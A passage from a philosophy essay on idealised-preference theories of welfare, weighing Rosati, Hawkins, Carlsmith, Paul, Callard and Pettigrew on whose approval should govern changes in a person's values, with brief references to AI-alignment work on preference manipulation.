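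Martha is a harder case for Rosati because she isn't wrong about anything. She probably cares what she would want with more information. But an informed Martha who keeps her present priorities may see how pleasant the medicated life is and still want her actual self to go on painting. An informed Martha who had lived on the medicine for ten years might want her actual self to take it, but the actual Martha may not care what that woman wants, since she expects the medicine to have changed the woman's mind along with her mood. The informed painter therefore meets only condition 2, and the medicated woman only condition 1. Unless a single self can meet both, the medicine can't be Martha's best choice by Rosati's test, although Hawkins has assumed that it is.

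### No conditions that are both reliable and accepted

Hawkins offers a general argument for why this happens. She reads the two-tier test as relying on ideal conditions, C*, that must meet two requirements. A person in C* must reliably want for her actual self what is really good for her. And people in ordinary optimal conditions must all regard C* as authoritative, because otherwise we couldn't be confident that they would care what they would want in C*.

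Rosati doubts that any conditions could serve even the first of these purposes. She has no faith that a fully informed and fully rational human being would always be right about their own good, and she doesn't think describing the conditions differently would help. She admits that few people share this doubt, so she then argues as if reliable conditions existed.

Most people, she supposes, would accept some set of improved conditions as authoritative. Martha might trust what she would want after a year of travel, long talks with other painters and no depressions. Maud might trust what she would want after a long prayer retreat. Hawkins labels the conditions that each woman accepts C+Martha and C+Maud, but these examples of them are mine.

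Each of them cares what she would want in the conditions she trusts. But this concern connects Maud with the facts about her good only if those conditions happen to be C*. After a retreat spent in prayer, she would presumably want even less pleasure than she wants now.

Hawkins adds that people who are neither delusional nor in the grip of strong emotion often defer to ill-informed or irrational judgements, and that some of them can't easily be brought to see the mistake. Perhaps very many could, but internalism is supposed to state a necessary condition, so one calm person who rejects C* is enough to refute it. She says the link between people and their future good is at best highly contingent, and a theory of welfare shouldn't have to guarantee it.

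### A link once the good is realised

Hawkins puts the necessary link somewhere else. Her example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper because she has to make a living. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value. Hawkins can't imagine anything that would convince her that writing is good in itself for Samia while all this is true.

On the simplest account, something is good in itself for a person at a time only if she responds positively to it then. Hawkins revises this twice. First, a friendship may be good for someone all year even though she doesn't think about it every minute, so ongoing positive engagement is enough if it leads to actual responses fairly regularly. Second, many philosophers think that a person can benefit from something she doesn't know about, such as the success of a project she has handed over to others. In that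 case, it is good for her only if she would have responded positively had she known about it.

Hawkins offers the result only as a necessary condition. For a person who is unaware of something, Hawkins imagines only that she knows about one more thing and everything else stays the same, so there is hardly any route for a manipulator to interfere with.

The response can also be much less than approval, such as a feeling, a sensation or a judgement of value. Hawkins suggests that people welcome pleasure while they feel it, at a level they don't control, even if they are also ashamed of it. If so, the few pleasures that catch Maud off guard can be good for her while they last, although she thinks they come from the devil. Rosati's test would make it much harder to count them as good for her.

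Two cases seem to count against Hawkins's condition. In the first, Maria would thrive as a writer if she could get through the excruciating early years, and surely it is good for her to keep going. Hawkins agrees, but only because it is a means to what comes later. In the second, a man is so depressed that he can't respond positively to anything. His family love him and are trying to get him into treatment, and it seems harsh to deny that their love is good for him now. Hawkins doubts that anyone who is still self-aware has entirely lost the capacity for positive response, but she accepts that while he can't respond to their love, it isn't benefiting him. She counts this among the things that make depression so bad, and holds that the family still have strong reasons to go on loving him and to get him treated.

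Hawkins doesn't claim to refute the two-tier test for goods that a person already has. That would require a case in which everyone agreed that something was good for someone and could also see that the test wasn't met, and it is very hard to know whether anyone passes. She argues instead that the test is unnecessary there, because Rosati designed it to supply an indirect link where a direct one is missing. If nothing of which a person is aware can be good for her now unless she responds to it, the direct link is never missing. For future goods, Hawkins thinks we should accept that no link is necessary. People won't always be moved to seek what is good for them, but they will respond to it if they get it.

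### What Rosati could answer

Rosati could say that Hawkins asks too much of C. Conditions 1 and 2 concern one person at a time, and neither requires everyone to trust the same conditions, so Maud's can differ from Martha's. Hawkins will answer that Maud's conditions don't reveal what is really good for her. But that treats the conditions like Enoch's watch, as a means of detecting an independent fact about Maud's good, and an idealising subjectivist doesn't believe there is one. Hawkins's argument is therefore much stronger against using the test to limit every theory of welfare than against a subjectivist who builds it into his own theory.

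That subjectivist must accept that if Maud trusts only selves who have spent a month in prayer, and those selves all want her to avoid pleasure, then pleasure can't be good for her, however much she would enjoy it. Some subjectivists will be willing to accept this in order to take Maud seriously. Others will think a theory is mistaken if it implies that an enjoyable life would do her no good, even if Maud agrees with it.

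Rosati might also deny that Maud is in ordinary optimal conditions. Hawkins describes these as the conditions in which most people make judgements most of the time, but Rosati's standard is somewhat higher because the person must not be overlooking readily available facts. Maud may never have looked into where her ideas about the devil came from, though she could easily find out. This reply would deal with some stubborn people, but not with a Maud who has read about the origins of her ideas and remains unconvinced, unless Rosati also requires her to reason well about what she has read. The more good reasoning Rosati requires, the more certain it becomes that everyone in ordinary optimal conditions will respect a well-informed self, but the less that respect depends on what the actual person cares about.

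Rosati has a better answer in Martha's case. Hawkins stipulates that the medicated life has the greatest net value for Martha, and a defender of the two-tier test can ask what makes that true. Martha would respond positively to painting if she refused the medicine, and to her friends and her new work if she took it, so both lives contain goods that meet Hawkins's condition. To rank them, we need a way to weigh the painting against the friendships, and the woman who paints may weigh them differently from the woman who has given it up. Rosati can say that the painter's reflective view of who should do the weighing ought to count for something, because the ranking is supposed to guide her life. Hawkins can reply that a ranking may be correct without guiding anyone, which is what she believes about future goods in general.

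Rosati's later work may help her here. In *Welfare and Rational Fit*, she presents being good for someone as a relation of fit that gives reasons, and holds that the person whom the good must fit is herself valuable. She could then trace the reasons to the person's value rather than to what the person happens to care about. This might help her explain how relief from toothache can be good for someone who respects no idealised self, and what is wrong with the property weekend, which treats the nurse as raw material for a more profitable woman. But if fit explains why something is good for a person, Rosati would have to show that nothing can fit a person unless it also passes the two-tier test. Martha's friendships, for example, might fit her very well even if they fail it.

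Hawkins's own proposal has much the same trouble with the weekend course as Lin's view had with the hypnotist. A nurse who comes home loving money, and then earns a great deal, will be delighted by it. Hawkins's condition is only a necessary one, so she doesn't have to conclude that the money is good for the nurse, but the condition gives her no reason to deny it. And if the life that followed were the best one open to the nurse, Hawkins's definition would make signing up for the weekend her best choice, whatever the nurse thought about the chanting.

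## Whose approval counts, and of what

Rosati's test, which consults the actual person under favourable conditions, is a compromise between two simpler constraints: consulting her as she is and consulting her idealised self. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) finds serious problems with both. If the actual person decides, nothing can correct her mistakes about how to idealise. If the idealised self decides, we need to know which idealised self to ask, but the constraint was supposed to determine that.

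### When the actual person decides

It seems natural for a subjectivist to idealise a person by the method she herself favours, if nothing outside her makes one method correct. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) goes further and argues that idealising already depends on views of this kind. Theorists typically ask what someone would prefer after rational reflection, with full information, no pressure and enough time. The paper counts these requirements as meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. That description fits a man who likes to decide calmly with the facts in front of him. But theorists also apply the requirements to the widow who would rather keep her illusion, even though the preference for full information is theirs and not hers.

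A person may also have no settled view about method. On some days, the young man from the religious community thinks he should trust argument, and on others what he feels in prayer. Idealising was meant to resolve conflicts among his values, but he would need a method to resolve this one, and he is torn about which to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. If someone forced the young man to choose, his answer might depend on the weather or on the last book he read, and his view of which answer represented him best might vary too.

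Even a settled view about method is only one of a person's attitudes, and it isn't obvious why it should overrule the rest. The same difficulty arose earlier with the woman who wants her colleague to fail and wishes she didn't, and it applies to consistency too. Suppose the young man values consistency, and the only consistent versions of him give up either prayer or argument. Consistency is one of several things he values, so he could weigh it against prayer and argument without having to give one of them up. Carlsmith suspects there is more to say for giving consistency a special place, but doesn't try to make that case.

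Carlsmith also objects that this constraint makes the person infallible about procedure. Her preferred method is used to assess all her other attitudes but is never assessed itself. A member of a sect might sincerely approve only of studying the sect's own books, and his idealised self would then never learn what the books leave out. Someone more adventurous might approve of looking at any pattern of pixels, including one that reprograms whoever sees it.

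People criticise their methods by looking at the results, as the young man does if his recoil from becoming an unbeliever makes him doubt open study. A constraint that treated his present trust in open study as final would not let these doubts count. A defender of the constraint could instead consult all the young man's attitudes together, so that he weighs the recoil against the trust. This is clearly better, because his views about method no longer outrank his other attitudes. But the combined verdict still could not be corrected, and he may be too divided to reach one.

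### When the idealised self decides

The sect member might well reject his own method if he knew more. But before we can ask which method he would approve of if he were idealised, we have to say how to idealise him, and it would be circular to answer "in the way he would approve of if he were idealised".

We can avoid the circle by testing routes one at a time and accepting any that is self-ratifying, as the egoist novel is. This test is well defined, but Carlsmith thinks it is far too easy to pass. A brainwasher could turn someone into a person who cares only about making paperclips, and who approves of the brainwashing because he believes it taught him what matters.

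The test still rules out changes made by a careless manipulator, who leaves the person with an older value by which to condemn the manipulation. But a thorough manipulator removes that value, so the test fails where a defender of the approval constraint needs it most.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) contains a formal constraint that gives the end self a similar role. It concerns AI systems that change people's preferences while interacting with them. Write τ for the whole course of the interaction, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, T. The paper scores the interaction by

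J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T),

which measures how far the person, judging by her preferences at T, still supports what happened. The paper's reason for looking back from T is that preferences expressed along the way may be momentary. A boy who hated every piano lesson may be glad of all of them at thirty. But if a system had made someone enjoy being manipulated, her final preferences would support the manipulation as warmly as the pianist supports his lessons. This isn't the paper's only constraint, so others might exclude such a system.

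*Constructive Alignment* mentions that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would help if the period began before the manipulation had taken full effect. But it would also count the disapproval of the boy who hated the piano, so someone would have to decide how long the period should be.

### Checking every step

Perhaps the person should be idealised gradually, with checks along the way. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for someone as whatever ten copies of that person would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years.

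This sounds very careful, but Carlsmith can't see why it should stop there, since he can describe a more thorough version of any arrangement. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed, and so might a billion years of thought. The checkers' own reasoning could also go wrong, so they seem to need checkers too.

A subjectivist can't justify stopping at ten copies in the way an accountant can justify stopping after two readings of the books. The accountant, like the owner of Enoch's watch, is trying to find out an independent fact, and may reasonably decide that a third reading isn't worth the time. The subjectivist has no such fact to appeal to, so he can't defend ten copies as a good approximation to a hundred unless he already treats the hundred as the standard, and then he has to explain why the standard isn't a thousand.

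The best reply is that the verdict may stop changing after enough checking. If ten, a hundred and a million copies all gave the same answer, it would hardly matter where we stopped. Carlsmith allows that this could happen. But given path dependence, we can't assume it, and we would still have to choose which procedure to extend. A million copies who argue with one another might settle on a different answer from a million who think alone. Copies also share the original's blind spots, so if a woman trusts horoscopes, adding copies of her may only increase the majority who trust them.

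*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong 2013) describes a chain of selves that starts with a man who wants to be more altruistic and ends with one who values everything, including rocks. In a comment, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines showing this chain to a young AI as an example of how not to idealise people. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, he says he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks for a general rule about which ways of making him cleverer are safe.

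Rosati would stop at ordinary good conditions, because those are the conditions in which people raise the question in the first place. This avoids the regress, but Carlsmith's worry can return in a milder form. A calm and sober woman may wonder whether she would still trust her present way of thinking after thinking about it longer, and her question doesn't seem confused.

### Approving of a step, a route or a result

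Deciding who must approve still leaves open what they must approve of. It could be each step as it comes, the whole route, or the self at the end. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much these can differ.

Suppose the altruist gives other people's interests a weight of 0.9, where 1 would mean counting them equally with her own. She approves of any self whose weight lies within 0.2 of hers. If w is the weight of the self who judges and w′ the weight of the self she is judging, she approves when

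|w − w′| ≤ 0.2.

The egoist novel would take her straight to 0.1, so she refuses to read it. Her bookseller then recommends four milder novels, each of which lowers a reader's weight by 0.2. If she reads them in order, her weight changes like this:

0.9 → 0.7 → 0.5 → 0.3 → 0.1

At every stage she approves of the next self, because the two differ by exactly 0.2. But the self who started the first book would reject the self who finished the last one, because they differ by 0.8.

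*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* contains an earlier story of this kind. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. This seems a good bargain, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. Suppose he is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more. He takes five pills, intending to stop there. But he is now slightly less of a pacifist and is comfortable with another 5%, so he takes five more, and eventually he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

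A constraint that only requires each self to approve of the next step permits all of this. In the altruist's case, it permits any final weight between 0 and 1, provided that no single step is larger than 0.2. It forbids the original novel but allows four books that together leave her with the same weight, so a manipulator could satisfy it by spreading the change over small enough steps.

If the first self must approve of the result, the altruist's idealised self can't have a weight below 0.7. This requirement protects her from the bookseller, but it doesn't restrict how she reaches the result. Her weight could be lowered to 0.7 by a single book or by a hypnotist overnight, and either would meet the requirement.

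Approval of the whole route is harder to work out, because the altruist's tolerance concerns selves, not routes. If she insisted on approving of the self at every stage, she would reject a route that took her from 0.9 to 0.5 and back up to 0.8, even though she approves of the self at the end. It isn't clear that she should, because a year of bitterness might teach her something about bitter people, and she might think the lesson worth the bitterness.

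She might also judge a route by its method. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people have preferences about what changes their preferences, as well as about what those preferences become. People generally welcome self-development, in which they choose to change by gathering knowledge or experience. In manipulation, someone else deliberately changes them without their permission, and the paper holds that this can happen even when they know about it and understand how it works. If the altruist cares about this difference, she might accept falling to 0.5 through years of volunteer work among ungrateful people, yet refuse to let a hypnotist take her to 0.7. In both cases, her judgment of the route would differ from her judgment of the result.

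As with the nurse's weekend course, the verdict also depends on how much she knows when she approves. A constraint on routes therefore has to specify whether she knows where the route leads. If she does, her view of the result will probably influence her view of the route.

The table shows the furthest self that each of four versions of the constraint permits, both in the altruist's series and in the same series in reverse.

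| Whose approval, and of what | Going down from 0.9 | Going up from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each self approves of the next | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| First self approves of every stage | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| First self approves of the result | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Last self approves of the result | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last version excludes nothing, since every self is within 0.2 of itself.

### The same series upwards

The right-hand column describes a selfish man who starts with a weight of 0.1. Four novels would raise it to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. He has the same tolerance as the altruist, so he rejects the generous man he would become as firmly as she rejects the egoist. The constraint keeps him from rising above 0.3, just as it kept her from falling below 0.7.

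None of the four versions both protects her and lets him improve. Step-by-step approval allows his whole improvement, but it also allows her decline, because whether a step is approved depends only on the size of the change and not on whether it is for better or worse. We could add that more concern for others is always an improvement, but we would then be relying on a view about the value of altruism and not on anybody's approval.

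Real people's tolerance need not work like this. A selfish man may admire generous people and wish he were one of them, so he would approve of 0.9 at once. The altruist may also have a standard that stays fixed as her weight falls, such as never caring less than 0.7. Even step-by-step approval would then protect her, because after the first novel she would see that the next self has a weight of 0.5 and refuse to go on.

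The economist David George's theory of welfare relies on standards that stay fixed in this way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports that George uses second-order preferences (another name for meta-preferences) to judge changes in first-order ones. If second-order preferences can change too, we seem to need third-order ones to judge those changes, and so on. George answers that most changes are in first-order preferences, and that we can still assess a person's welfare when second-order preferences change, as long as they don't change in tandem with the first-order ones.

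This is convincing for smoking. Someone may come to crave cigarettes without wanting the craving, so her unchanged wish gives us a fixed standard for judging it. It helps much less with the egoist novels, because they change both what the reader wants and what she wants to want. In the example, each time her weight moves down by 0.2, her zone of approval moves down by the same amount. George's condition fails there, and it will fail wherever someone has a real change of heart.

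### Keeping the first self involved

Several commenters on Armstrong's chain suggest ways to let people change without letting them drift. One suggests a limit of two or three steps between the actual person and the idealised self. Two steps would permit a weight of 0.5 for the altruist, which she rejects, but would still rule out 0.7 for the selfish man. The limit also means very little until someone defines the size of a step, since the four novels could count as four steps or as one.

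Another suggestion is that the first self should remain the judge and approve each later self after hearing its case. The self at 0.7 would explain to the altruist why she should care a little less about other people, and then the self at 0.5 would argue its case. But if the first arguments work, she may no longer give others a weight of 0.9 when the second self speaks. Her standard of approval then shifts with each step, as it did before. If the arguments are not allowed to change her, she will reject the self at 0.5 however good its arguments are.

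A third commenter suggests that the first and last selves argue directly, and that idealising stop when the first is no longer convinced. Asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing, he proposes that neither side may use a method that the other would regard as brainwashing if they had all the facts. This is a sensible rule for a debate, but it lets an informed version of the actual person decide what counts as brainwashing, rather than the actual person, who doesn't have all the facts. We therefore need to know how the informed version became informed.

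Lukas Gloor doubts that the first self should have a vote before going through the arguments. He imagines a white man in the eighteenth century who rejects an argument for giving black people rights because the same reasoning would give rights to women. The man finds that conclusion absurd only because he is wrong about women. Gloor's point is strong if, as he assumes, each step is sound and fits the first self's basic values. But in the altruist's case, going through the arguments means reading the novels, and the woman who has read them all has a weight of 0.1. If nobody may vote before reaching the end, only the end self can vote, and it approves of itself.

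*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* recommends that Gandhi bind himself in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend his most valued possessions with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. This solves his practical problem, even though he will want to raise the limit to ten once he has taken five. But the solution doesn't explain why the earlier man has the right to bind the later one. A selfish man at 0.1 could equally swear never to let himself rise above 0.3.

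The actual person also changes, and this weakens even the requirement that she approve of the result. Suppose the altruist actually reads the first novel this spring. By the summer her weight is 0.7, so a self at 0.5 becomes acceptable. If she reads another in the autumn, 0.3 becomes acceptable too. A constraint that always depends on what she approves of at the time would eventually permit the same decline as step-by-step approval did.

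A defender of the constraint can reply that the woman's values changed between the spring and the autumn, so we should expect different answers about what is good for her. That seems consistent, but it means that the constraint protects her only from imaginary selves with values far from hers, and not from gradually becoming one of them. Consulting her as she was on some fixed date would protect her from this too, but it is hard to see what would make one date the right one.

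### Choosing an idealised self to trust

One proposal for subjectivists is that a person has many idealised selves, and the actual person may choose among them. Its main example is Greenie, who wants good health, friends and interesting work, but cares most about protecting the environment. A fully informed and coherent version of her might be a conservationist, a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist. The conservationist and the eco-terrorist would probably despise each other. We can't rank these selves by how well informed or coherent they are, because all of them are fully informed and coherent.

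Under the proposal, being most like Greenie doesn't make a self the one she should listen to. Several selves may be equally close to her, depending on whether we count her values or weigh them by strength. And how she happens to be now is only a fact about her psychology, with no special authority.

It also considers letting the idealised selves vote. They might use a Borda count, in which each self ranks the n options and gives n − 1 points to its favourite, n − 2 to the next and so on. This would probably favour moderate careers over terrorism. But Greenie could never work out the result for herself, and the winning option's supporters might have incompatible reasons for choosing it. If she heard the result, she might reasonably feel no inclination to follow it, so the vote could alienate her from her own good.

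Under the proposal, Greenie should do what one idealised self would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she were aware of them all. The proposal compares this self to a trustee, who doesn't simply carry out the beneficiary's present wishes and has wide discretion over both ends and means. Greenie is free to choose any of them as her trustee. She may well pick the climate scientist whose life most resembles hers, but she might also look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is what she has been looking for all along.

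This resembles the view that idealised selves have no authority until a person grants it, except that Greenie's choice is hypothetical and limited to selves who are informed and coherent. She can also make mistakes after choosing. If she commits to the conservationist's advice and then starts to follow the banker's, she isn't excused merely because the banker was on her original list. The banker has to be an idealised version of her as she is now, with her new commitment and whatever she has invested in keeping it.

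The limited list deals with part of Carlsmith's complaint about asking the actual person. The sect member can't choose a self that has read only the sect's books, because no such self is on his list. Greenie can also draw on anything she cares about when she chooses, so the proposal doesn't give views about procedure priority over everything else.

The proposal works less well if Greenie is torn. It requires a single self that she would choose, and its defence concedes that without one the original problem remains. She might choose the conservationist on an ordinary morning and the eco-terrorist on the day a forest burns down. Her choice might also depend on which of them she met first.

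Under the proposal, her choice from the list also can't be mistaken, because information and coherence have already removed the errors and the rest is up to her. A subjectivist can reasonably say so. But the hypnotised nurse and the altruist who has read the egoist novel are informed and coherent too, so they will be on their lists. In these disputed cases, only the actual person's choice keeps them from having authority. If the selfish man picks a contented egoist from his list, that isn't an error under the proposal, however many generous selves he passed over.

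The proposal is also in some tension with its own reason for ignoring similarity. If Greenie's present outlook is only a set of psychological facts, it is unclear why the choice should depend on it. A defender of the proposal can reply that she has to choose somehow and has no other outlook to use. That may be the best anyone can do, but it bases her authority on the lack of an alternative, not on anything that makes her a good judge.

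Finally, she has to know what she is choosing between. The proposal is about what she would choose if she were aware of all her idealised selves, with the acknowledgement that nobody really could be. A long conversation might be enough for her to understand the marine biologist, but she could no more understand a self like galaxy Joe than Joe can. She would have to rely on a simplified description, and a different description might lead her to a different choice. If someone enlarged her mind until she could understand such a self, the person choosing would no longer be quite the actual Greenie, and we would have to ask whether the actual Greenie approved of the enlargement.

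## Improvements a person rejects in advance

An approval constraint protects the selfish man who refuses to read novels that would make him generous, just as it protects the altruist. Many people will think he would be better off without that protection. According to the conservatism objection, which generalises from cases like his, some changes are for the better even though the person opposes them beforehand, and a theory that excludes them from the route to her idealised self wrongly defines her good by her present limits.

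### Refusing to find out

Carlsmith describes someone who cares little about the truth and would, if he could, alter his own mind so that he stopped inquiring and permanently believed comforting falsehoods. Suppose a shopkeeper is like this about his health. He has asked his doctor never to tell him anything, and would take a drug that permanently ended his curiosity. He also has a tumour that a surgeon could easily remove. Every route he approves of leads to a self that has never heard of the tumour, and so doesn't want the operation for him. Under a strict approval constraint, the operation is therefore not good for him, a conclusion no better than recommending petrol to Williams's drinker.

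A defender could require approval only for changes in a person's aims and give the idealised self all the facts whether the person wants them or not. The shopkeeper's informed self would then presumably want the operation.

Exempting facts from the need for approval helps less with a dogmatist who refuses to hear the other side. Suppose a man who despises immigrants has broken with his daughter because she married one. She keeps inviting him to dinner. He refuses because he has seen two friends who used to share his opinions accept similar invitations and become devoted to their sons-in-law. He already knows what his son-in-law does for a living and how he treats his wife. But he has never spent an evening with the man, and he expects that doing so would change what he cares about.

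The father thinks he is protecting himself from corruption, as the altruist does when she avoids the egoist novel. Both are calm and sober, correctly predict how the experience would change them, and don't care what they would want afterwards, so Rosati's test gives the same answer for both. Yet most readers will think the father ought to go to dinner and that it would do him good. A defender of the constraint has to find some difference between him and the altruist besides our liking one result and disliking the other.

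### Deciding without knowing what it will be like

A more general criticism is that nobody's advance verdict on a large enough change is worth much. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that changes a person in two connected ways. It teaches her what a new kind of experience is like, which no description could have taught her, and it changes what she most cares about or how she defines herself.

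Paul opens with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. The vampires are charming, and they all recommend it. A friend who has accepted admits drinking blood seemed disgusting to him at first, but says one has to become a vampire to understand its value. The person deciding knows as much as any human can, and still doesn't know what being a vampire would be like.

Her main example is having a first child. Someone who tries to choose by comparing life as a parent with life without children doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her, and can't find out until she has had the child. She also doesn't know what preferences she will judge that life by, since having the child may change them.

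If Paul is right, a woman who dreads becoming a mother is refusing something she doesn't yet understand, and an approval constraint lets her refusal determine which idealised selves may speak for her. But the argument undermines approval as much as refusal, because a woman who longs for a baby knows just as little about what having one will be like. If ignorance disqualifies both judgments, the constraint has no informed verdict to rely on, and neither woman can give one until she has become a mother.

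Asking people who have already changed is of limited help. Paul suggests that Dracula's kiss may distort what vampires want, in which case their enthusiasm is a result of the change and poor evidence that the change is good. The father could say the same of his two friends.

Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates our ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that having a child may not be transformative for such a person. Amy Kind thinks someone with a good enough imagination could extrapolate from an evening's babysitting to parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience they can't describe. It seems reasonable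 to look without knowing what one will find.

These are good arguments against refusing a change just because it is unfamiliar. But the box doesn't alter anyone's idea of a good experience, so the people who have looked are still judging by standards the rest of us share. If a hundred men told the father they were glad they had gone to dinner, he would only conclude that such dinners change what nearly everyone cares about. He would still be opposed if he had better information about the evening, because he mainly objects to what he would care about afterwards, and he has predicted that correctly.

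### Working towards values one only partly grasps

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how people can acquire new values through their own efforts. She is writing about agency rather than what is good for people, but advance approval plays very little part in her answer.

Callard first considers what she calls the self-endorsement model, which she finds in Harry Frankfurt, Christine Korsgaard and Gary Watson. On this model, a person steps back from some feature of herself and approves or disapproves of it, as an addict may reject his craving. Callard accepts that people do this but denies that they can gain a value this way. Suppose a woman values only her looks, her independence and equality. If she asks whether looks matter, she can't help judging partly as someone who thinks they do. She could ask whether a person who valued only independence and equality should also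 value looks, but she isn't that person, so she can't use the answer to decide what to do. If she instead decided that her concern for her looks didn't fit with her other values, she would believe that she ought not to care about her looks but would still care about them.

She might set out to change herself to match that belief, as someone who values health may join a gym hoping to come to like exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation and raises a dilemma for it, adapted from Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or through someone else's influence, and she didn't create it.

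Defenders of an approval constraint face a version of this problem. If a person approves only of changes that her present values support, the constraint allows only developments of what she already cares about. But it is hard to see what else her approval could be based on.

Callard escapes the dilemma by giving authority to the later self. Someone who wants to love classical music has an inkling that she is missing something. She takes a class, arranges to meet a friend at a concert so that she can't back out, and pinches herself to stay awake. Pinching makes sense only as a step towards listening without it, so we have to judge it by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. Callard calls such people aspirants, and says that they "don't pre-approve of the person that they're trying to be" but hope that this person will approve of them. Until they have finished, they can't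 be certain that they want the value they are trying to acquire.

The inkling gives aspirants a direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul proposes that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Callard objects that wanting discovery for its own sake gives no reason to prefer one discovery to another. Becoming a vampire would presumably reveal at least as much as becoming a parent.

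Callard also discusses people who are attached to not valuing something. Some see their indifference to art as a sign that they are unpretentious. A bitter wife may feel that she can respect herself only by withholding affection from her husband. Such people expect to lose something if they change, and Callard says they may be right. But some do change, and people who were fiercely attached to their independence can become wonderful parents. An approval constraint applied too early would have ruled out that change.

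None of this excuses the hypnotist. Callard holds that parents, teachers and lovers typically can't give someone new values unless she takes part. One could therefore limit the route differently, by requiring the person to do much of the work herself. This would exclude surgery and admit the music student. But it might also admit a recruit at the property company's weekend course who senses that rich people understand something he doesn't, imitates them eagerly, and pinches himself to stay awake through the last seminar. By the standards of the self he is working towards, he seems to be making good progress.

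Appealing to aspiration doesn't help much with the father's case either. A defender of the constraint could count the music student's wish to hear more as a weak form of approval, and so accept her route. The father has no such wish, and though he sometimes misses his daughter, he regards this as a weakness to overcome. Callard allows that a chance experience can start someone aspiring, so he might soften if he ran into the couple in the street, but until something like that happens he is not working towards anything.

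### Approving of the procedure

Approval constraints are less conservative than the objection suggests, because people often welcome changes in their own values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and can't understand why anyone would value frivolity. He would still like to value it a little more, as his friend Gail does, and feels sure that he gradually would if he spent time with her. He approves of the change without first seeing what is good about frivolity.

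Giang knows roughly where he will end up. Someone who doesn't could still approve of the procedure and leave the result open. But a dogmatist usually objects to the procedure too, though perhaps only under one description. The father will probably agree that people should hear both sides before they condemn a man, but he will say no if asked whether he should have dinner with his son-in-law. A defender who counts the general answer can put the dinner on the route, but the altruist probably thinks that people should read widely, so her general answer would put the egoist novel on the route too. If the defender counts the specific answers instead, the father and the altruist both stay as they are. Neither choice gives the verdict most people want in both cases.

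### Counting approval given afterwards

The father will be glad that he went to dinner, and perhaps his later approval should count. But a brainwasher's victim will also be glad of what was done to him, so later approval can't be enough. One might count it only when it is predictable and comes from ordinary experience.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah meets both conditions. She wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She now greatly prefers to wait, but if she conceives now, she will most likely love the resulting child so much that she would rather have had that child than any other. She can predict this, and there is nothing sinister about a mother's love. Yet that future love seems a terrible reason not to wait. This is partly because of what the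 child would suffer, so the case doesn't directly concern what is good for Deborah. But it shows that a person can foresee being sincerely glad of a choice and still have no reason to make it.

A person may also fail to approve of her choice later, whatever she chooses. In Bykvist's example, a woman would wish she were single if she married, and would wish she were married if she stayed single.

Pettigrew's own solution is to give some weight to the values of each of a person's selves and take an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the father now rates staying away from his daughter at 6 and making peace with her at 2. If he stays away, his later self will still rate that life at 6. If he makes peace, his later self will rate that life at 9. Let w be the weight of his present self and 1 − w the weight of his later self. Making peace comes out better when

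2w + 9(1 − w) > 6,

that is, when w is less than 3/7. Letting his present self decide amounts to setting w at 1, and counting only his later approval amounts to setting it at 0.

Averaging lets a person's opposition count without making it decisive. But the same numbers could describe the altruist and the egoist she would become, so any weighting that supports the father going to dinner would also support her reading the novel. A theorist could use different weights for the father and the altruist, but would need a reason that didn't already assume which change was for the better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also objects that averaging treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and assumes that we can meaningfully compare how much two different selves value things.

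### Denying that the change is an improvement

A subjectivist can also accept that a change someone rejects at every level is not an improvement by her own standards, and deny that there are any other standards to judge it by. This seems right in one of Derek Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a valuable estate, and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. His later self may be very happy on the estate, but it would be odd to tell the young man that this life is what is good for him.

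The father's values are divided. He misses his daughter, prides himself on judging men fairly, and would be ashamed to learn that he had wronged someone. A self that took these values seriously might well want him to go to dinner, so going may be an improvement by his own standards even though he rejects it. Many real dogmatists are probably divided in this way, so the conservatism objection has fewer clear cases than it first seems to. But this reply gives up the approval constraint for divided people, because it overrules the father's considered refusal by appealing to other things he cares about.

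The subjectivist has to say that the dinner would not be good for a man with no such divisions. One of the father's friends may have been like that, and may now say that he was wrong for years and is grateful to the daughter who dragged him along. The subjectivist can agree that the friend's life is going well by the standards he has now, but not that going was already good for him while he was still refusing, and some people will find that very hard to believe.

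### Reasons for caution

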